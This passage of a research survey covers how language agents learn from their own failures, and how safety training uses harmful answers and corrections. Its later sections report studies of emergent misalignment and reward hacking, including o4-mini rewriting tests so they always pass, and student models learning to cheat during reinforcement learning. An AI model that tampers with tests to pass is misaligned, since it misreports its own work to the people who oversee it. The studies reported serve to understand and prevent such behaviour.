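Lessons from a few failures did help on unseen tasks in *Recursive Experiential-Working Memory Evolution for Long-Horizon Agent Harnesses* (2026), and the result supports the same explanation. The agent's memory drew on failures from only 16 tasks, and the researchers screened changes to it on 12 others. Success on 86 unseen tasks rose by 9 to 17 points, but only where those tasks still contained the kind of failure that the memory addressed. On airline customer-service tasks, the agent already solved 73% or 81%, depending on the test set, which left little to repair.

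Models may also fail to act on their own advice. Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis (2025), in *Illusions of reflection*, asked eight models to write trick questions like the one about a bat and a ball. Each question needed a tempting wrong answer and a single right one, and could not be copied from the published tests. When a question broke a rule, the model reflected on the failure and tried again.

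Reflection raised the share of valid questions from 23% to 44%. But when the second attempt also failed, it failed in the same way as the first in 484 of 567 cases (85.4%). A few types of failure were very common, so 74.7% would have matched even if the second failures had been drawn at random from the usual mix. The excess is only about 11 points. A plain retry without reflection worked about as well as two of the three styles of reflection, and its share of repeated failures was similar (88.8%, compared with 84–85% after reflection). In one case, o4-mini chose a riddle about lily pads because it wrongly reasoned that the riddle was not part of the published tests. After reflecting, it chose the same riddle again for the same reason.

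This experiment covers one unusual task, and other language models graded the answers, agreeing only moderately with human judges. It does show that a model can state a rule correctly and then break it in the next answer.

### What successful runs add

Zhao and colleagues then relaxed their rules one at a time, using Qwen3.5-27B. In one version, the agent learned from successful runs instead of failures. In a second, it still learned from failures but could read the verifier's report, which for customer service tasks listed the actions the agent had missed. In a third, it could return to the environment for ten more turns to investigate what had gone wrong.

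Learning from successful runs improved results on unseen tasks the most, and it gave the best final score on all four WebArena sites. The verifier's report and the extra turns helped less, and allowing 20 turns instead of 10 added little. Learning from a mix of successes and failures generally led to lower scores than learning from successes alone.

Zhao and colleagues explain that a failure shows what went wrong, while a success shows a complete procedure that works. Suppose an agent learns from a failure that it should have changed the address on an order. It still has to work out when to ask for the new address and which record to check first, both of which a successful run would show.

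However, the successful and failed runs also differed in task difficulty. The successful runs came from tasks the model had solved in all three attempts, and the failed runs from tasks it had failed in all three. Lessons from the easier tasks may simply suit the unseen tasks better. A fairer test would use tasks the model solves about half the time and compare lessons from its successes and failures on the same tasks.

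Allard, Teinturier and colleagues (2026), in *Experiential Reflective Learning for Self-Improving LLM Agents*, got the opposite result with GPT-5-mini. Their agent used apps on a simulated phone, and the test phones had the same apps but different contacts, files and appointments. The figures are success rates in percent.

| Lessons | Carrying out tasks | Searching for information | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
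| None | 43.1 | 53.6 | 48.3 |
| From successes only | 52.1 | 47.6 | 49.9 |
| From failures only | 50.0 | 67.9 | 58.9 |
| From both | 51.4 | 60.7 | 56.1 |

The whole advantage of failures comes from only 28 search tasks, each run three times. The conditions were also much more favorable than in Zhao and colleagues' work. The agent knew whether it had succeeded, the failures came from ordinary tasks, and a stronger model chose 20 relevant lessons for each new task. Each lesson included a description of when it applied, such as "when sending emails to calendar attendees". Failures can therefore produce lessons that transfer, at least to new tasks with the same tools. On τ²-Bench, lessons from both sources raised success only from 36.7% to 38.0%.

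### Lessons trained into the weights

In *Don't Forget What You Just Learned*, Kansal, Ullrich and colleagues (2026) train a model on lessons from its own failures. After a failure, an agent based on Qwen3.6-27B reflects on the run and writes up to 24 short examples of how to proceed in similar situations. For each failure, the researchers train a separate small LoRA adapter on these examples with SFT, which takes about a minute and a half. The agent retries the task with the adapter and, if it fails again, makes a last attempt without it.

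On GAIA, a set of 165 questions that require web research and work with files, success rose from 38.8% to 55.8%. This gain reflects repair of failed tasks rather than transfer to unseen ones, because the agent used each adapter on the task that had produced it. The agent solved seven of the 28 additional questions on the last attempt without an adapter. Three plain attempts per question would have raised success by 10.9 points, so the advantage over plain retries is about 6 of the 17 points, or ten questions.

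The repairs seem to last longer than successes from lucky retries. The researchers took 185 failures from three benchmarks and had the agent repeat each task three times, with up to two attempts each time. The agent succeeded all three times on 18.9% of the tasks with the stored lessons and on 9.7% with plain retries.

Kansal and colleagues tested transfer by training 28 adapters on failures from GAIA's easiest level and trying them on 86 harder questions, each time choosing the adapter whose original task was most similar. Success rose from 40.7% to 51.2%, while a plain second try reached 43%, about seven questions fewer. That difference is encouraging but not much larger than the variation between runs, since the same model solved 35 of these questions on the first try in this test and 31 in the main experiment. In a test on office tasks, adapters from one category solved three of six failures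 in another, but six is too few to conclude much.

The researchers also ran all the GAIA questions in random order and let the agent reuse earlier adapters. Across three settings, the agent tried them on 282 later failures and solved 41 (14.5%). When the researchers picked the least similar adapter, it solved 9.6%, fewer than when it simply tried again. In the best examples, the earlier and later tasks share a procedure. An adapter from a question about publication lists later helped the agent count the revisions of a Wikipedia article, because both tasks require going through every page of results before counting.

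The method repaired 27.7% of the GAIA failures when it trained a separate adapter for each failure, but 16.7% when it trained a single adapter on all the lessons. A larger shared adapter did no better. Ordinary fine-tuning also puts every lesson into one set of weights, though it can change far more weights than an adapter can.

Training examples that include a correct action may transfer more easily to new tasks. *Agent Learning via Early Experience* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that agents do better in unfamiliar settings when they learn by comparing their own actions with an expert's than when they only imitate the expert.

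### Training a model to write better lessons

Another approach is to train the model that writes the reflections and leave the acting model alone. Ge, Romeo and colleagues (2025), in *SAMULE*, build the training data in four steps:

1. A language model compares a failed attempt with a reference solution and writes a reflection on it.
2. It reads several attempts at the same task, builds a list of error types and labels the errors in each attempt.
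3. It groups failures of the same type from different tasks and writes general advice for each type.
4. It merges all three into one reflection on the original attempt.

SFT then trains a smaller model to write the merged reflection from the failed attempt alone. On TravelPlanner, a benchmark for planning trips with many constraints, Claude 3.5 Sonnet produced a valid plan for 4.4% of requests without reflections, 5.6% with Reflexion and 20.0% with the trained model's reflections. The rate was still 18.3% when the training data was made without reference solutions, so the data did not depend much on them.

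The agent reached only 9.4% when shown the general advice from the third step unchanged. The trained model did better by fitting its advice to each failure, which agrees with the finding in *Sentry*.

The requests were new, so the skill of reflecting transferred. But the agent still had to fail, read a reflection and retry the same request, so it got better at fixing failures on new tasks, not at succeeding on the first try. A separate customer-service test allowed no retries. The agent predicted each customer reply and reflected during the conversation when the actual reply was unexpected. Its success rate rose from 64.9% to 76.0% in retail and from 46.4% to 55.3% for an airline. Reflexion reached 69.8% and 48.5%, respectively.

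*Training Language Agents to Learn from Experience* (Shalev, Ding and Jamnik, 2026) aims to improve an agent's performance on future tasks. A reflecting model reads three or five of the agent's runs, including any successes, and rewrites the agent's general instructions. The agent then tries a new batch of tasks with these instructions, and the process repeats ten times. Both models are copies of Qwen2.5-7B, but only the reflecting model is trained with reinforcement learning.

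The training reward still measures repair, because the program scores the new instructions by having the agent repeat the tasks that the reflecting model has just read about. The goal of writing instructions that will help in future appears only in the prompt. The final test, however, measures transfer, because it uses task types that were absent from training. The table gives success rates in percent for two task types from ALFWorld and four from MiniHack, a set of small grid games.

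| Task type | Original instructions | Untrained, 3 runs | Trained, 3 runs | Untrained, 5 runs | Trained, 5 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cool an object and place it | 13.3 | 42.4 | 49.2 | 38.8 | 48.0 |
| Place two objects | 27.7 | 34.6 | 42.5 | 28.3 | 41.2 |
| Cross a dark room | 35.0 | 48.4 | 51.9 | 42.8 | 48.1 |
| Read an item | 29.1 | 34.7 | 38.4 | 32.2 | 40.0 |
| Put on an item | 24.8 | 26.6 | 30.0 | 22.8 | 34.1 |
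| Zap with a wand | 10.4 | 18.8 | 14.1 | 23.1 | 27.8 |

The trained model wrote better instructions than the untrained one in 11 of 12 comparisons, and the average difference across all 12 was six points in its favor. The improvement over the original instructions is less certain, because the researchers chose the best of ten versions using the same tasks they used for the final score. Both models had this advantage, so the comparison between them is fairer.

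Transfer to a different environment gave mixed results. Shalev and colleagues trained the reflecting model on MiniHack and tested it on all six types of ALFWorld task. The version that read five runs at a time beat the untrained model on four types and gained an average of six points. The version that read three runs did worse than the untrained model on all six, by an average of eight points. The researchers attribute the drop to the smaller batches, which more often earned no reward during training. They add that a small batch of difficult tasks may contain no successful run, which makes a useful lesson harder to extract.

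## Harmful answers used as failed attempts in safety training

In safety training, the failed attempt is an answer that helps someone do harm, and the correction is a refusal or a safe alternative. Harmfulness can't be checked against an answer key, so the verifier is usually another language model. The failed attempt is also riskier to imitate than a wrong sum, because a model that learns to write harmful answers may give them to real users.

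### Critique and revision in Constitutional AI

*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic, 2022) started with a model trained only to be helpful. When asked to help someone get into a neighbour's wifi, the model recommended an app. The researchers told it to identify what was harmful in this answer, and it wrote that the intrusion would violate the neighbour's privacy and might be illegal. When told to rewrite the answer, it advised against the plan. The model critiqued and rewrote its answer four times per request, each time guided by a principle drawn at random from a list of 16.

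The researchers then fine-tuned a pretrained model on the requests paired with the revised answers. They left out the harmful answers and the critiques, so this fine-tuning could not train the model to imitate either. They describe the data as the final revisions in one place and as the revisions from every round in another. The set covered 182,831 harmful requests, and they also included two helpful answers for each of 135,296 ordinary requests to keep the model useful.

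Crowdworkers found the fine-tuned model less harmful than the helpful-only one, but more harmful than a model trained by reinforcement learning on human judgements of harm. The fine-tuned model was also less helpful than both. It then went through a stage of reinforcement learning in which a language model judged which of two answers was less harmful, and this made it the least harmful of the models compared.

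The critiques often contained inaccurate or overstated criticism, yet the revisions were generally less harmful than the original answers. Small models wrote better revisions after a critique, but large ones did about as well when told to revise without one. A false critique does less damage here than in ReflectEvo because the training text leaves out the critiques.

### REFLECTOR

Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *REFLECTOR*, keep the harmful answer in the text. They were concerned with requests that hide a harmful purpose inside a puzzle or a story. The answer may begin innocently and turn harmful later, when a habit of refusing in the first few words no longer helps. They built the data in five steps:

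1. The model answers 1,500 disguised harmful requests.
2. The researchers cut each answer off at a random point.
3. GPT-5 reads the beginning and writes what is wrong with it and what to do instead.
4. The text continues to a refusal or a safe alternative. In the main description, the model being trained writes this part, and in the appendix GPT-5 does.
5. A rule-based filter checks the format and looks for a change from a harmful beginning to a safe ending.

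They added 500 ordinary requests, with the answers in the same reflective format.

A random cut can fall before anything harmful has appeared. GPT-5 will probably still find fault, because its instructions always describe the beginning as incorrect. Fixed rules can filter out these examples only roughly. Ma and colleagues also don't mention masking the beginnings from the loss. If they didn't mask them, SFT trained the model to write harmful openings as well as reflections on them.

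In the reinforcement learning that follows, a safe final answer gets a reward of 1, and a harmful one gets 0. Reflecting adds 0.3 if the final answer is safe and subtracts 0.3 if it is harmful. The program rescales the two rewards before combining them. A model that reflects and then refuses therefore gets a higher reward than one that refuses without reflecting.

The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B. The first three rows give the percentage of harmful requests that the model answered harmlessly. "Ordinary SFT" uses a standard safety data set, and STAIR is an earlier method that trains a model to reason about safety before it answers.

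| Test | Untrained | Ordinary SFT | STAIR | REFLECTOR, SFT only | REFLECTOR, SFT and RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undisguised requests (WildChat) | 38.5 | 42.7 | 69.9 | 72.4 | 81.2 |
| Disguise used in training | 10.0 | 12.5 | 55.8 | 88.2 | 92.3 |
| Three other disguises, average | 36.9 | 38.2 | 77.6 | 92.2 | 95.4 |
| Grade-school maths (GSM8K) | 84.5 | 72.0 | 87.6 | 88.2 | 90.2 |
| General knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | 44.3 | 41.6 | 44.9 | 45.1 | 45.2 |

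The safety gains are large, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the reflections, because the ordinary SFT data differed from REFLECTOR's in its requests as well as its answers. Training on plain refusals of the same 1,500 disguised requests would be a fairer baseline. The closest comparison is a model that skipped SFT and went straight to reinforcement learning, with an instruction to reflect. It reached 87.9% on the disguise used in training and 76.8% on WildChat, so SFT on the reflection data added only about four points to each. SFT did more for general ability. On AdvGLUE, a language test with deliberately misleading wording, accuracy was 68.3% with SFT and 54.2% without it.

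Ma and colleagues also trained a model without the reward for reflecting, and it did worse. But three of its five scores match the SFT-only model's to two decimal places, which would be unlikely for two separately trained models, so the comparison is doubtful evidence that the reward helps.

After training, the model answered most unfamiliar requests harmlessly. It gave harmless answers to 90.6–92.3% of requests with the original disguise when its training data used one of three other disguises instead. The share of harmless answers rose from 21% to 91% in conversations that approached a harmful goal over several turns, and from 8.5% to 81% when a request came after examples of harmful answers.

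Ma and colleagues did not measure how often the model refuses harmless requests. They used 200 prompts from XSTest, a test suite for exaggerated caution, but treated all of them as harmful. The model scored 100% on these prompts, but a model that refused everything would get the same score. The maths results show that the model does not refuse ordinary questions, but they don't cover harmless questions that sound dangerous.

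They attribute the improvement in maths to a general habit of checking, but answer format may also have contributed. In one of their examples, the untrained model answers a question about successive discounts with just "C", while the trained model writes out the calculation.

It is also unclear how often the model recovers from a harmful beginning. In one test without added examples, the untrained model answered 76% of harmful requests harmlessly. The trained model did so every time and reflected first in 85% of cases, so it must have reflected on many requests that the untrained model would have handled safely. When the researchers blocked the token that introduces a reflection, safety on the training disguise fell only from 92.3% to 90.8%. Ma and colleagues conclude that the model has internalised the correction, but it may instead have written the reflection without the token or learned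 to refuse from the start. *First Try Matters* similarly found that reflective training mostly improved first answers.

### Discarding an unsafe beginning

*Backtracking Improves Generation Safety* (Zhang, Chi and colleagues, 2024) replaces the written reflection with a single reset token. When the model writes this token, the software removes everything before it from the output shown to the user. The model can still read the removed text while it writes the new answer.

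The data came from pairs of safe and unsafe answers to the same request. A safety classifier checked random beginnings of the unsafe answer until it found one that was already unsafe, which avoids much of the uncertainty about REFLECTOR's random cuts. For a request x, an unsafe beginning u and a safe answer s, the SFT loss is

L = −log P(reset, s | x, u) − log P(s | x).

The first term trains the model to reset after an unsafe beginning u, and the second trains it to answer safely from the start. Neither term trains it to write u.

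The team followed SFT with DPO on two kinds of pair. In one, the preferred text is the unsafe beginning, a reset and the safe answer, and the rejected text is the complete unsafe answer. Both texts start with u, so its probability cancels when DPO compares them. If v is the rest of the unsafe answer, what remains is

log P(reset, s | x, u) − log P(v | x, u),

measured relative to the model as it was after SFT. DPO therefore trains the choice between resetting and continuing, with no direct push towards the unsafe beginning. In the other kind of pair, the model learns to prefer a complete safe answer to one that it abandons halfway for an unsafe one.

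The table gives the percentage of unsafe answers to 1,033 harmful requests. The baselines used the same data without resets.

| Model | Training | Without resets | With resets | Answers with a reset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | SFT | 10.6 | 9.0 | 2.4 |
| | SFT, then DPO | 10.8 | 6.1 | 60.6 |
| Llama-3-8B | SFT | 5.3 | 4.8 | 0.2 |
| | SFT, then DPO | 5.2 | 1.5 | 49.9 |

SFT alone barely helped because the models almost never reset. After DPO, Llama reset on half of the requests, although its baseline gave unsafe answers to only 5%. Many resets must therefore have been unnecessary, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge. Their training pairs never penalise the model for replacing one safe answer with another. On the harmful requests, users waited about a second longer for the first visible word. On a general helpfulness test, the models almost never reset, and scores rose slightly for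 Llama and fell slightly for Gemma. This study, too, did not test the models on harmless requests that sound harmful.

Another test gives more direct evidence of recovery than anything in REFLECTOR. The experimenters supplied a compliant opening to the answer, so the model could not succeed by refusing from the first word. The baseline Llama model gave unsafe answers 85.0% of the time, compared with 2.6% for the version with resets.

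Resetting discards the whole answer, which is wasteful when only one sentence in a long answer is unsafe. *Backtracking for Safety* (2025) instead has the model go back to the unsafe passage and replace only that. In *Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback* (2026), the model outputs the type of violation and how far to go back.

*Beyond Safe Data* (2026) inserts safety reflections into pretraining text. The resulting small models recognised unsafe content better than models given safety training only after pretraining. *ThinkSafe* (2026) fine-tunes a reasoning model on its own answers that a safety classifier has accepted. It uses no failed attempts, so it is the safety equivalent of success-only fine-tuning.

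### Whether misconduct in the data spreads

Training a model on bad behaviour in one area can make it misbehave in others, an effect called *emergent misalignment*. Neither Ma and colleagues nor Zhang and colleagues tested for it. Most of the experiments that did test for it used bad answers with no reflection or correction after them, so they offer only an analogy for what an unmasked failed attempt in reflection data might teach.

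In *Correct, Don't Delete*, Epifano (2026) fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on equal amounts of bad medical advice and ordinary conversation. Afterwards, 28.5% of the model's coherent answers to 56 questions chosen to reveal misalignment were misaligned. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found this effect consistently in only two of 12 open models. Stopping training early usually prevented it while keeping over 90% of the performance on the trained task.

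*Reward hacking*, earning a high score without doing the intended task, can spread from very few examples. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) had o4-mini solve Countdown puzzles by editing one file, while a second file contained the test. They kept the 15,599 solutions that passed. In about 1.2% of these, o4-mini had cheated, for instance by rewriting the test so that it always passed. After SFT on these solutions, the student models almost never cheated. But during reinforcement learning that rewarded passing the test, several learned to cheat, and Qwen2.5-7B ended up doing so on over 96% of puzzles. Without the SFT, Qwen2.5-7B did not learn to cheat. Llama-3.1-8B did not cheat in either case.

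The student models also copied o4-mini's way of cheating. Qwen2.5-7B rewrote the test, while a smaller model that discovered cheating by itself changed the puzzle's target number. In another experiment, with the total held at 2,000 examples, a higher share of cheating examples made models start cheating sooner.

The cheating solutions in this study passed the same kind of filter that most reflection pipelines apply to corrections. A "correction" that passes by tampering with the test would enter the data as a success, and masking the failed attempt would not remove that correction.

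### Masking, replacing and framing the bad behaviour

In *TAME*, Masud and Parvez (2026) tested masking on the same collection of bad medical advice. They measured which words fine-tuning had made more probable and masked the top 40% of them while training a new model. This reduced misaligned answers from 8.6% to 0.4% in a small Llama model, while masking a random 40% of words reduced them only to 8.0%. A small Qwen model showed the same pattern. The masked words stayed in the text, so reading bad advice seems to do much less harm than training to write it. However, each condition had only one training run, and the selected words carried more of the loss than the random ones, so masking them also left the model less to learn from.

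Epifano compared deleting bad answers with replacing them. Deleting a quarter of the bad medical answers lowered the misalignment rate from 28.5% to 26.8%, a change that could be due to chance, while replacing those same answers with correct ones lowered it to 19.5%. Deleting a quarter of the reward hacking examples left the hacking score unchanged, while replacing them with honest solutions lowered it from 63.5 to about 42.5 out of 100.

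These results apply quite directly to Constitutional AI's data, which also pairs a harmful request with a corrected answer, but only by analogy to REFLECTOR, whose failures stay in the training text. They also suggest that a correction need not match a particular failure to reduce misalignment. When Epifano briefly retrained the misaligned model, corrections of the original bad advice reduced misalignment to 2.4%, and correct answers to other medical questions reduced it to 2.5%. The same amount of ordinary conversation reduced it only to 14.9%.

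Another approach keeps the bad answer in the loss but changes the text before it. In *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), the training prompt asks for the bad behaviour, and the model then shows less of it when not asked. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) reports that models trained to hack under such prompts were about as well aligned as models that never learned to hack. Training on documents that describe hacking as acceptable made models express that view but did not preserve their alignment in the same way.

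A reflection can't replace such a prompt because it comes after the misconduct, and a warning label would have to come before it. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) uses a special token as this kind of label, which the model reads but never learns to write. Models trained this way were markedly safer than models that also learned to produce the token, though the researchers don't know why.

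Even a data set without bad answers can teach misconduct. In *Training a reward hacker despite perfect labels*, Azarbal reports that reward hacking increased after a model trained on correctly labelled answers it had written under a different prompt. In 32% of the reasoning texts, the model stated an intention to pass the tests, so the reasoning may have taught misconduct that the final answers did not show. Agent-Reflex and ERL also delete part of the prompt that produced an answer, but the part they delete is useful advice. Azarbal describes a safer way to change the prompt, in which the model writes answers under a prompt that discourages misconduct and then trains on them under a more permissive one.
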